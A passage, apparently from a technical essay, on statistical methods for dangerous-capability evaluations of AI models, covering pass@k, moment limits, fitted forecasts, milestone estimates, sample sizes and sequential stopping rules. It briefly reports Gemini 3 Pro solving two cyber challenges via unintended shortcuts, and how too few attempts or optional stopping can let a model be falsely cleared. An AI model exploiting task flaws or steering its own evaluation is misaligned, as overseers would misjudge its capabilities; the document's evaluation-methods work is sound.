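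Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro, so the number of attempts can't explain the improvement. But it had longer attempts and extra tools, including web search, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model.

When one success is enough to count a task as solved, a flaw in the task can also decide the result. On two of the eleven solved challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended, and counted both as solved. If a flaw let a model pass an otherwise impossible challenge by accident in 1% of attempts, the challenge would have a 53% chance of being counted as solved after 75 attempts. Evaluators who run many attempts therefore need to check the successes carefully.

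Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 was above Google DeepMind's alert threshold, but the company decided that the model had not reached the critical capability level, at which it could help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. The company based this decision partly on preliminary results from 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, none of which the model completed.

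A sensitive test with a one-success rule is good for deciding when to look more closely, because a false alarm leads only to further investigation. The decision to clear the model then depends on the second test. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, solving none of them would give a 95% upper bound of 21% on the share of such attacks that Gemini 3 Pro could complete at least once in N attempts.

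### The case for counting one success

An outsider can apply a one-success rule to the logs without any statistics. The rule is also cautious on a single task, since a model with a true success probability well below 10% can still meet it. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, which no number of failures can rule out.

For many tasks, it matters whether a model succeeds sometimes or always. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model both succeeded and failed on 45 of 79 tasks from a hacking benchmark, and another did so on 39. On any of these tasks, a single attempt could have failed even though the model was able to solve it. The paper suggests that future exercises could report pass@k.

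The rule also encourages elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator can try a different prompt or tool on each attempt, because a failure doesn't cancel an earlier success, though it would lower an average. This incentive would have been useful in 2024, when Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers. But it applies only to evaluators who want to find the capability. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold benefits from running fewer attempts, which Anthropic's procedure allowed.

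Anthropic could also argue that missing a model near the threshold was not very dangerous. Its original policy called for new evaluations every three months and a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company also tested models that had reached four times the computing power of the last one tested. If a second round used fresh attempts on the same tasks, a model with a 10% success probability on all five would go undetected in both rounds only 5% of the time, but a model with that probability on just three would go undetected in both 52% of the time. Anthropic later conceded that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer.

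These advantages don't make up for the lack of a stated error rate. Neither Anthropic's model card nor Google DeepMind's report says how often a model at the threshold would go undetected. That can range from almost never to most of the time, depending on the number of attempts and how the model's abilities are spread across tasks. A developer could keep the simple rule but set the number of attempts in advance, state the success probability the rule is meant to detect, and publish the worst-case chance of a miss.

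An error rate would not show whether the threshold is set at the right level. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) objected that Anthropic's threshold, a 10% pass rate on half the tasks, is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. They wanted companies to base their thresholds on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, as some other industries do for accidents that could kill many people. That would give the 10% figure a justification, but evaluators would still need enough attempts to tell whether a model had reached it.

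Publishing the number of successes and attempts for each task would also help. AISI announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to solve "The Last Ones", a claim that requires only one success. But it also reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is enough to calculate a confidence bound. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

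## Estimating success over more attempts than were run

An evaluator who runs each task five times can estimate pass@5 directly, but someone who wants to misuse the model may be able to try hundreds of times. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Five trials would all fail 99% of the time, giving the same result as a task the model can never solve. But in 500 attempts, the model would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Adding more tasks to the suite generally isn't enough to solve this problem, even though some of them should produce a lucky success.

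### What five trials per task can determine

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, ask whether an evaluator who runs only n trials on each task can determine pass@k for k above n. They assume unlimited tasks, so the evaluator knows exactly what share of tasks have 0, 1, 2, …, n successes.

The share of tasks with c successes is the population average of

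C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c)

where p is a task's success probability. Multiplied out, this contains powers of p up to p^n. The shares therefore fix the averages of p, p², …, p^n, which statisticians call the first n moments of the distribution of p, and they contain no other information about it. With five trials, for example, the share of tasks with five successes is the average of p^5.

The failure rate over k attempts, 1 minus pass@k, is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k. If k is at most n, the evaluator knows the average of each power. Pass@6 also requires the average of p^6, which counts from five trials don't determine.

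Two populations can therefore agree on every count and still differ in pass@k. The following pair does so for five trials:

| Population A: success probability | Share of tasks | Population B: success probability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 27.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| 88.7% | 27.8% | 72.4% | 41.7% |
| | | 100% | 8.3% |

In both populations, exactly one sixth of the tasks have no successes in five trials, one sixth have one success, and so on up to five. But population B contains tasks that the model can never solve, so its pass@50 is 91.7%, compared with 99.9% for population A. An evaluator who ran five trials on each of a million tasks could not tell the two apart.

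The numbers in the table come from standard formulas for numerical integration, which Singh and Singh also use. Their example has 64 trials per task and two populations, one with success probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the other with a finite list of them. As k grows, the failure rate falls slowly in the first population, as 1/(k + 1), but eventually falls exponentially in the second. They prove that such a pair exists for every k above n.

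Some sets of moments are exceptions because they fit only one distribution. One example is the toy population in which three quarters of the tasks have a 20% success probability and the rest have 80%. The average of (p − 0.2)² · (p − 0.8)² is zero there, and it can be zero only if every task has one of those two probabilities. The highest power in this expression is p^4, so five trials per task are enough to determine the average. Another example is a population in which the model never succeeds. With a finite number of tasks, though, an evaluator can't confirm that an average is exactly zero, and Singh and Singh warn against concluding that a task is impossible because no successes were observed.

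For the average success rate, adding tasks was always at least as good as adding the same number of trials to old ones. That is no longer true for pass@k with k above n. More tasks make the shares more precise, but only more trials per task reveal further moments. (The theorem concerns pooled counts from randomly drawn tasks. On a fixed suite, enough trials of each task would eventually reveal its success probability, so the obstacle there is an ordinary shortage of data.)

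### How wide the range is in practice

To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 recorded attempts per task. They took four sets of results for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, on competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming contests (CodeContests). Each set has between 127 and 140 tasks. They then calculated every failure rate at k = 1000 that would be consistent with 16 trials per task, assuming unlimited tasks with the same mix of difficulty:

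| Tasks and model | Failure rate at k = 1000 in the full data | Range from 16 trials | Highest divided by lowest | Same range as pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, smaller model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 83% to 99.9% |
| MATH, larger model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 92% to 99.997% |
| GSM8K, larger model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| CodeContests, larger model | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 | 22.5% to 49.7% |

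The CodeContests result, with a factor of 1.5, is more worrying for safety tests than the MATH result, with a factor of more than 2,600. On MATH the larger model almost always succeeds eventually, so even a huge relative uncertainty about its failures changes pass@1000 by less than 8 percentage points. On CodeContests, where it fails most tasks, the same 16 trials leave a range of 27 points. If the trigger were a pass@1000 of 30%, even unlimited tasks with 16 trials each would not settle whether the model was below it.

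With 64 trials per task, the range for the smaller model on MATH narrows to 6.6–6.8%, and the ranges for GSM8K and CodeContests shrink almost to single points. These figures still assume unlimited tasks, so they leave out the usual sampling error. Singh and Singh chose the four cases deliberately and make no claim about how common wide ranges are.

Tasks with a success probability between about 1/k and 1/n are the most likely to cause trouble, because they rarely produce a success in n trials but often do in k. For five trials and 500 attempts, these are tasks with a success probability between about 0.2% and 20%. The share of such tasks does not reliably predict the width of the range. When Singh and Singh kept the hard tasks in a synthetic suite fixed and varied only the easy ones, the relative width changed by a factor of 28 with 16 trials and by a factor of more than 10^16 with 64. An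 evaluator therefore has to calculate the range rather than rely on a rule of thumb.

### A bound from the tasks with no success

That calculation needs a valid set of moments, and the estimates from a small suite may not form one. In the invented data, no task had five successes, so the estimated average of p^5 is zero, which is impossible if the average of p is 10%.

Singh and Singh give a simpler bound that works for any number of tasks. It uses only the share of tasks with no success in n trials, which estimates the failure rate at n. The evaluator first computes an exact binomial interval from a to b for that rate. Then, for any k of at least n,

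a^(k/n) ≤ failure rate at k ≤ b

To derive this, let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that all n trials of a task fail. The chance that k attempts all fail is then X^(k/n). X is between 0 and 1 and the exponent is at least 1, so X^(k/n) can't exceed X. Averaging this inequality over tasks gives the upper limit. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality again, because X^(k/n) is a convex function of X. With n = 1 and a known average success rate, these limits reduce to the earlier ones on pass@k, and the same two extreme populations reach them.

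In the invented data, eight of the ten tasks had no success. The two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate at five attempts runs from 44.4% to 97.5%, which gives:

| Measure | Calculation for the upper limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@10 | 1 − 0.444² | 2.5% to 80% |
| Pass@50 | 1 − 0.444^10 | 2.5% to 99.97% |

A developer who only wants an upper bound can use a one-sided 95% limit for a, which is 49.3%. This lowers the bound on pass@10 to 76%, but the bound on pass@50 is still 99.9%. Even if all 50 trials had failed, the one-sided bound on pass@50 would be exactly 95%, so the data would provide almost no information about success over fifty attempts per task.

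The method is conservative because it treats a task with one success in five trials the same as a task with four. Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 evaluations for each of their four cases, with 16 trials per task and the original number of tasks. The interval contained the true failure rate every time, but it was very wide. For CodeContests, the median interval for pass@1000 ran from about 10% to almost 100%. An interval that used every task's success count would be narrower. Singh and Singh describe how to build one but have not implemented it.

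### Forecasts from a fitted distribution

The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution. They choose its two parameters, α and β, to make the observed counts as likely as possible, and then calculate pass@k from the fitted curve:

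forecast pass@k = 1 − Π (β + i)/(α + β + i), multiplied over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1

For the invented data, the best fit is about α = 0.093 and β = 0.877. It gives a pass@5 of 20%, matching the direct estimate, and a pass@500 of 47%. This looks far more informative than the interval above, but the extra information comes from the assumed shape. Two other invented populations make the same counts slightly more likely and give very different forecasts:

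| Assumed population | Likelihood of the data, relative to the beta fit | Pass@5 | Pass@50 | Pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted beta distribution | 1 | 20% | 35% | 47% |
| 80% of tasks impossible, 10% with p = 20%, 10% with p = 80% | 1.2 | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% of tasks with p = 1%, 10% with p = 20%, 10% with p = 80% | 1.6 | 21% | 52% | 99.5% |

In other words, the beta shape determines how many of the eight unsolved tasks are merely hard. It also rules out impossible tasks, so the forecast pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, even if slowly. If every trial fails, however, the best fit gives every task a success probability of zero, and the forecast pass@k is 0% for every k. The fitted forecast then fails in the same way as the Wald interval, which is when a developer most wants to use it.

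Kazdan and colleagues have good evidence that their method beats earlier ones. They took records of 10,000 attempts on each of roughly 100 to 200 problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (which tests whether models comply with harmful requests), and used a small part of these records to forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. Their method's forecasts were the closest to the full data across models and data sets. A common older method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, often predicted success rates above 100%. Another, which sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

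They also changed how the evaluator allocates trials among tasks. Each trial goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. This concentrates trials on the hardest tasks, because pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on them. In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 total trials, the typical error in forecasting pass@1000 was about 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with the new rule. But the success probabilities in that simulation were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which is a beta distribution, so the fitted model was correct by design.

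In another simulation, half the tasks had a 30% success probability and the other half were impossible. With equal allocation, the forecasts were too high, because a few failures on each impossible task could not show that it was impossible rather than hard. Concentrating trials on the unsolved tasks removed most of the overestimate. However, the bound from the previous section requires the same number of trials on every task, so an evaluator who does this can't use it. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited trials, the forecast may not converge to the true pass@k if the tasks' success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution.

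Singh and Singh measured the error that comes from the shape alone, by fitting a beta distribution to the counts expected from 64 trials on unlimited tasks. In this comparison they gave tasks with no recorded success a small positive probability:

| Tasks and model | Pass@1000 from 10,000 attempts per task (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, smaller model | 92.9% to 94.0% | 91.3% |
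| MATH, larger model | 96.6% to 97.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K, larger model | 99.6% to 99.9% | 99.999% |
| CodeContests, larger model | 30.9% to 33.0% | 27.7% |

The forecast was outside the interval in all four cases. For GSM8K, it understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 85, although the error in pass@1000 was only about 0.2 points. The other three errors were between 1 and 4 points, which is small for a forecast this far ahead. But all three forecasts underestimated the model's capability, which is the dangerous direction for a safety claim. The CodeContests result is less certain because the model never solved 87 of the 140 tasks in 10,000 attempts, and the result depends on whether those tasks are impossible.

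A more flexible model can represent easy and hard groups of tasks separately. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of one to four beta distributions and choose the number with a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. They forecast pass@60 from five trials per task and compared the result with an estimate from all 80 recorded trials:

| Collection | Tasks per benchmark | Average error, observed rates substituted | Average error, beta mixture |
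|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first set | 30 | 12.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Competition mathematics, second set | 30 to 53 | 8.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 17.9 points | 1.6 points |

The mixture is clearly better than substituting observed rates, but that is a weak baseline when trials are scarce. The mixture's flexibility contributed little to the improvement, since the criterion selected a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits. The moment limit also leaves little room for flexibility with five trials. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 free parameters, and n trials determine only n moments, so five trials can support at most two components.

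Tironi and colleagues also compute 95% confidence intervals. For pass@60 on one 30-task mathematics competition, with five trials per task, the intervals were 25 points wide on average and contained the 80-trial estimate for all 20 models. This is a fairly easy test, because the intervals include the uncertainty from drawing different tasks, while the 80-trial estimate uses the same 30 tasks. The intervals also depend on the fitted shape being correct and the number of tasks being large. Neither is safe to assume for a suite of ten tasks on which the model rarely succeeds.

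Fitted forecasts are still useful for planning, for instance in deciding which tasks to give another hundred trials. Singh and Singh recommend reporting them separately from direct estimates and from the range consistent with the counts, along with a check against held-out trials. That seems right, because a developer who reports only "forecast pass@500: 47%" for the invented data would hide that the counts are also compatible with 20% and 99.5%.

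### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and Catt, 2024) describes a milestone method for estimating success rates on long tasks that a model almost never completes. Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on tasks such as acquiring resources and spreading without human help. The method splits a task into steps, starts the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, and multiplies the success rates of the steps. If a model passes each of four steps 10% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.01%. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

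The method can produce very low bounds from few runs. On the four-step task "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every step. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which reanalyses this result, the reported upper bound on the success rate was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a 97.5% upper bound of 8.8%, or about 1 in 11. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the model must pass all four steps in order.

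Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They chose ten tasks that the model completed often enough for its success rate to be measured directly, and ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the model also submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the measured rate fell outside the method's interval on one task. When they counted any correct final answer, it fell outside on seven tasks, and the method's estimate was too low on all seven.

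Two of those seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which chance in the 100 full attempts could explain. Others were large, such as on a task about quantities of freon, where the method's upper limit was 65% and the model succeeded 91% of the time. On the hardest task, which is the most relevant to rare dangerous abilities, the upper limit was 0.3%, but the model succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts (exact 95% interval 0.6% to 8.5%). The likely reason is that a model can reach the answer by a route the evaluator didn't plan for, which Højmark and colleagues expect to be more common in complex tasks.

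When the model couldn't complete a task even in steps, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert pick the best of several actions the model proposed, and lowered the estimated success rate with each pick. Their formula at least halves the estimate at every step, even if the model's first suggestion is always right. On a trivial task of repeatedly doubling a number, the estimate was 0.4% for a model that succeeded 96% of the time.

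Later work still studies rare successes, but it has not made the milestone bound safe to use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses the 2024 data in a conditional calculation, and notes that a model may never reach the prepared states by itself and that its attempts may share a hidden cause of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each of many queries is to produce a harmful output, and extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to a much larger number of users. It leaves uncertainty estimates for its forecasts to future work. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and describes the field as still in its infancy.

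## How many tasks and trials are needed to bound a rate below a trigger

An evaluator can work out before the first trial how much data a claim will take. The simplest plan clears the model only if every trial fails. The exact bound for zero successes is at or below the trigger when the number of trials, n, satisfies

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − trigger)

For a 20% trigger the right side is 13.4, so the plan takes 14 trials.

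Cancer researchers use the same formula to decide when to stop testing a drug. *Re-formulating Gehan's design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial* describes a design in which doctors first choose a response rate that would justify more research. They then treat just enough patients that a drug with that rate would be likely to produce at least one response. If no tumour responds, they stop. With a 20% response rate and a 5% error limit, they would treat 14 patients.

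A plan can also allow a few successes. The evaluator then looks for the smallest n at which a model exactly at the trigger would have that many successes or fewer at most 5% of the time:

| Trigger | Trials, no successes allowed | Trials, up to one success | Trials, up to two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

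Halving the trigger roughly doubles the number of trials needed. Raising the confidence level adds fewer. To bound a failure rate below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the certification of control policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives about 45 runs without a failure at 90% confidence, 59 at 95%, and 90 at 99%.

The table assumes independent trials with the same success probability, as in repeated attempts at a single task. It also works for the fixed-suite rate if every task gets the same number of trials, because differences between tasks only make success counts this low less likely.

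### The chance of clearing a safe model

A plan that rarely clears a dangerous model may also rarely clear a safe one. Statisticians call the chance of clearing a model that really is below the trigger the plan's power. It depends on how far below the trigger the model is:

| Plan for a 20% trigger | False clearance at a true rate of 20% | Chance of clearing at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
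| 14 trials, no successes | 4.4% | 87% | 49% | 23% |
| 22 trials, up to one | 4.8% | 98% | 70% | 34% |
| 30 trials, up to two | 4.4% | 99.7% | 81% | 41% |
| 37 trials, up to three | 4.5% | over 99.9% | 89% | 49% |
| 50 trials, up to five | 4.8% | over 99.9% | 96% | 62% |

With 14 trials, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has only about an even chance of passing, even though its rate is a quarter of the trigger. The 14-trial plan is therefore efficient only if the developer expects the model to almost never succeed.

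The number of trials needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the trigger. To clear a model with a 10% rate at least 80% of the time, the evaluator needs 82 trials and can allow up to ten successes. For a model with a 15% rate, the evaluator needs roughly 370 trials. *CORE-RL* reports the same rapid growth for policies whose failure rate is close to the limit.

Showing that one model is safer than another can take many more prompts than bounding a single model's rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers one model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and another that does so on 0.5%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. Bounding a single model's rate below 1% takes 299 prompts if none of them produces harmful output.

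### Choosing a plan

The evaluator can find a suitable plan in five steps:

1. Decide which rate the claim concerns, and set the trigger and the limit on false clearance (here 20% and 5%).
2. Choose a true rate at which the model ought to pass, and how often it should pass at that rate (say 5% and 80%).
3. Starting with no successes allowed, find the smallest number of trials that keeps false clearance at or below the limit.
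4. Calculate the chance of clearing the model at the rate from step 2. If it is too low, allow one more success and go back to step 3.
5. Write down the plan before the first trial, including how to score a run that crashes or times out.

With these numbers, the search ends at 30 trials and up to two successes. Howman (2013), in *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes*, describes nearly the same procedure for early cancer trials and warns that the resulting sample sizes behave erratically because successes come in whole numbers. Here, allowing two successes in 29 trials would put false clearance at 5.2%, just over the limit. An evaluator who runs 29 trials can therefore allow only one success, and clears a model with a 5% rate just 57% of the time, compared with 70% for 22 trials and 81% for 30. Howman advises checking whether a small change in the error limits would save many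 trials. An evaluator willing to accept 5.2% false clearance could run 29 trials and still allow two successes, but must decide this before seeing the results.

### From trials to tasks

For the task-population rate, it is safest to read the counts in the first table as numbers of tasks. If trials on the same task always agree, repeating a task adds no information, and the evaluator needs 14 unsolved tasks to get below a 20% trigger. Five tasks that the model never solves leave an upper bound of 45%, whether each is run once or a thousand times. A suite of five tasks can therefore show that the rate is below a 50% trigger, but not that it is below a 40% one.

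The table applies exactly when each task is drawn at random and tried once. If the five successes in the invented data had come from one trial on each of 50 randomly drawn tasks, the 19.9% bound would have held for the success rate across the task population, and the developer could have made the broader claim with the same number of trials.

With several trials per task, the required number of tasks depends on what the evaluator assumes about clustering. A plan with a 20% trigger, five trials per task and no successes allowed needs 14 independent trials, so three tasks would be enough if all tasks were equally hard. With the ICC of 0.59 and design effect of 3.3 from the invented data, the 14 independent trials become 47 clustered ones, or ten tasks. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution with the same ICC, seven tasks are enough. A plan that must work for any distribution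 needs 14 tasks.

Kaur objects to putting an effective sample size into the exact bound, because that bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while the design effect only corrects the variance. The gap between seven and ten tasks shows that the objection matters in practice. The shortcut is more cautious here, but it is still an approximation. A public claim about a wide range of tasks should rest on the figure of 14.

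### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the evaluator can afford 50 trials and wants to estimate the task-population rate. At an ICC of 0.59, the way the trials are divided makes a large difference:

| Tasks × trials per task | Effective sample size | Standard error if the average rate is 10% | Guaranteed upper bound if every trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 4.2 points | 5.8% |
| 25 × 2 | 31 | 5.3 points | 11.3% |
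| 10 × 5 | 15 | 7.8 points | 25.9% |
| 5 × 10 | 8 | 10.7 points | 45.1% |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply the two-part variance formula to a fixed budget. The variance due to chance in the trials depends only on the total number of trials, so spreading that total over as many tasks as possible gives the lowest standard error. In their example of 400 trials, 100 tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 trials each.

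That example assumes more clustering than they found in any of their tests, but the advice hardly depends on that assumption. They measured ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use. At an ICC of 0.30, the standard error would still be 61% lower with 100 tasks.

The lowest ICC came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. Few published ICCs come from tasks that a model rarely solves, so this one is useful for planning dangerous-capability tests. At an ICC of 0.30, ten tasks with five trials each have an effective sample size of about 23 instead of 15. However, the estimate comes from only one model on 26 questions, and Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and other failed runs as wrong answers.

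The same paper also recommends an error bar that divides by the total number of trials, and says that five or more trials per task substantially stabilise the estimate. That error bar treats all trials as independent, which contradicts the paper's own variance formula.

All of this assumes that a new task costs no more than another trial of an old one. For realistic hacking or biology tasks, most of the expense is often in writing the task. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

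best number of trials per task = √( (cost of a task / cost of a trial) × (1 − ICC)/ICC )

If writing a task costs as much as running 50 trials and the ICC is 0.59, the best number of trials per task is about six. Ten tasks with five trials each would cost as much as 550 trials, compared with 2,550 for 50 tasks with one trial each. With a budget of 550 trials, an evaluator who ran each task only once could still afford only ten tasks, and the effective sample size would fall from 15 to 10.

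Repeats are also the better choice when the trigger refers to the tasks in the suite, or when no more tasks exist. They are necessary for measuring pass@k when k is above 1, and they are the only way to rule out a high success rate on any individual task. Under the correction that Colombi and colleagues use for many categories at once, an evaluator with ten tasks needs 24 failures in 24 trials on a task to put that task's success rate below 20%, with 95% confidence for all the unsolved tasks together. Five failures in five trials put it only below 65%, the figure given earlier.

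Adding more tasks of the same kind also stops helping eventually. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that, for leaderboards that rank AI agents, no number of tasks from one benchmark can remove the uncertainty that arises from some models suiting that benchmark better than others. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks makes the ranking more reliable if the benchmarks are about equally informative and cost nothing extra to set up. A suite of hacking tasks written by one contractor probably has the same weakness. If the contractor favours a kind of vulnerability that the model happens to be bad at, a hundred more of its tasks will still underestimate the model's ability. Hiring two or three contractors to write fewer tasks each would be a better use of the money, though each contractor adds a setup cost.

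### Adding trials until the bound clears

A developer who runs 14 trials and sees one success has an upper bound of about 30%, and would naturally run a few more. If the next eight trials all fail, the bound falls to just below 20%, and the developer could report that the model passed a 22-trial test. But the number of trials depended on the results, because the developer would have stopped at 14 if there had been no successes and would probably have gone on to 30 after a second success.

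Each of these three looks at the data has a false clearance rate below 5%, but the developer gets three chances. If the true rate is 20%, the model has a 4.4% chance of passing at the first look, a 2.6% chance of failing the first and passing the second, and a 1.6% chance of passing only at the third, so its overall chance of being falsely cleared is 8.6%.

Checking after every trial would give the same 8.6% up to trial 30. The number of successes never goes down, so the bound can fall from above the trigger to below it only when the plan starts to allow one more success, at 14, 22, 30, 37, 44 and 50 trials. A developer who keeps going to 50 trials has an 11.8% chance of falsely clearing the model. With no limit on the number of trials, a model exactly at the trigger would be certain to pass eventually.

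Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the same effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments. Testing at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time with one look, 11% with three looks, and 19% with ten. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, Pocock found that investigators in 33 had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

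The problem applies to any ordinary confidence bound. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that such a bound's coverage holds only for a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data, and describes peeking to decide the sample size as a well-known form of p-hacking. In the invented example, the 19.9% bound is valid if the developer planned 50 trials from the start, but not if the developer checked the results along the way and decided to stop at 50. An outsider cannot tell from the results alone which of these happened.

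### Plans with scheduled looks

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials and the maximum number of successes in advance. Under the plan with 30 trials and up to two successes, the evaluator can still stop at the third success and report that the model has not passed. Stopping early in this way never increases the chance of false clearance, because it only removes chances to pass. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, which is also safe provided the final size and the allowed number of failures are already fixed.

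The evaluator can also schedule several looks at the data and use a stricter significance level at each one. For three looks, Pocock's correction replaces the 5% level at each look with 2.21%. The correction requires the number of looks to be fixed in advance. In his example of a lymphoma trial with five looks, the level was 1.58%. The p-value at the last look was below 5% but missed that stricter level, so he concluded that the apparent advantage of one drug combination was interesting but not proven.

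For a small number of trials, the evaluator can calculate the exact error instead of relying on Pocock's figures, which are based on normally distributed data. With a 20% trigger, the evaluator only has to move the looks from 14, 22 and 30 trials to 17, 25 and 33, again allowing no successes at the first, one at the second and two at the third. If the developer plans these looks in advance, a model exactly at the trigger passes 4.9% of the time in total. A model with a 5% rate passes 80% of the time, nearly as often as in the 30-trial plan, and needs only about 24 trials on average.

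### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every trial. The evaluator compares two candidate rates, such as the 20% trigger and a safe rate of 5%, and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the safe rate divided by their probability under the trigger rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. Each success multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, which offsets the effect of about eight failures.

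The evaluator stops when the ratio is high enough to clear the model or low enough to give up. For 5% false clearance and an 80% chance of clearing a model at the safe rate, Wald's boundaries are

clear the model at (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16, give up at 0.20/(1 − 0.05) = 0.21

Seventeen straight failures clear the model, and two successes in the first nine trials end the test without clearing it. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 20 trials on average at a true rate of 5% and about 10 at 20%, compared with 30 for the fixed plan. The actual averages are somewhat higher, because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.

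*AgentAssay* (2026) applies this test to AI agents to check whether an update has lowered an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. It reports that a fixed plan needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The figure of 34 looks like an error, because Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases. The sequential test therefore needs roughly half as many trials on average as the fixed plan.

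The drawback is that nobody knows in advance when the test will end. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why few clinical trials have used the test, and says it may never reach a decision if the true rate lies between the two candidate rates. That is slightly too pessimistic, since the test eventually ends with probability one. An evaluator can also set a maximum number of trials and treat a model still undecided at that point as not cleared, which can't increase the chance of false clearance.

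### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a yes-or-no result for one trigger, while a confidence sequence gives a range of plausible rates after every trial. With at least 95% probability, all of these ranges contain the true rate, so the developer can check the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a method based on betting. For each candidate rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on successes and failures at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true rate. If it is, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the evaluator rejects a candidate as soon as the gambler betting against it has that much. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is one such gambler's wealth, so raising the boundary from 16 to 20 would guarantee the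 5% limit no matter when the developer stopped. Reaching the boundary would then take 18 straight failures instead of 17.

That gambler bets on a true rate of exactly 5%. A gambler who spreads the money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% does reasonably well whatever the true rate is, but needs 29 straight failures to reject 20%, about twice as many as the fixed plan. For 5 successes in 50 trials, the second gambler's upper bound is about 29%, compared with 19.9% from the exact method. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) reports a similar loss of precision over much longer runs, with intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

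Hsu and Shekhar estimate a new model's average on a fixed set of questions, which is the fixed-suite rate, without asking all of them. They use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative. They were surprised that picking questions at random sometimes worked better than more sophisticated rules.

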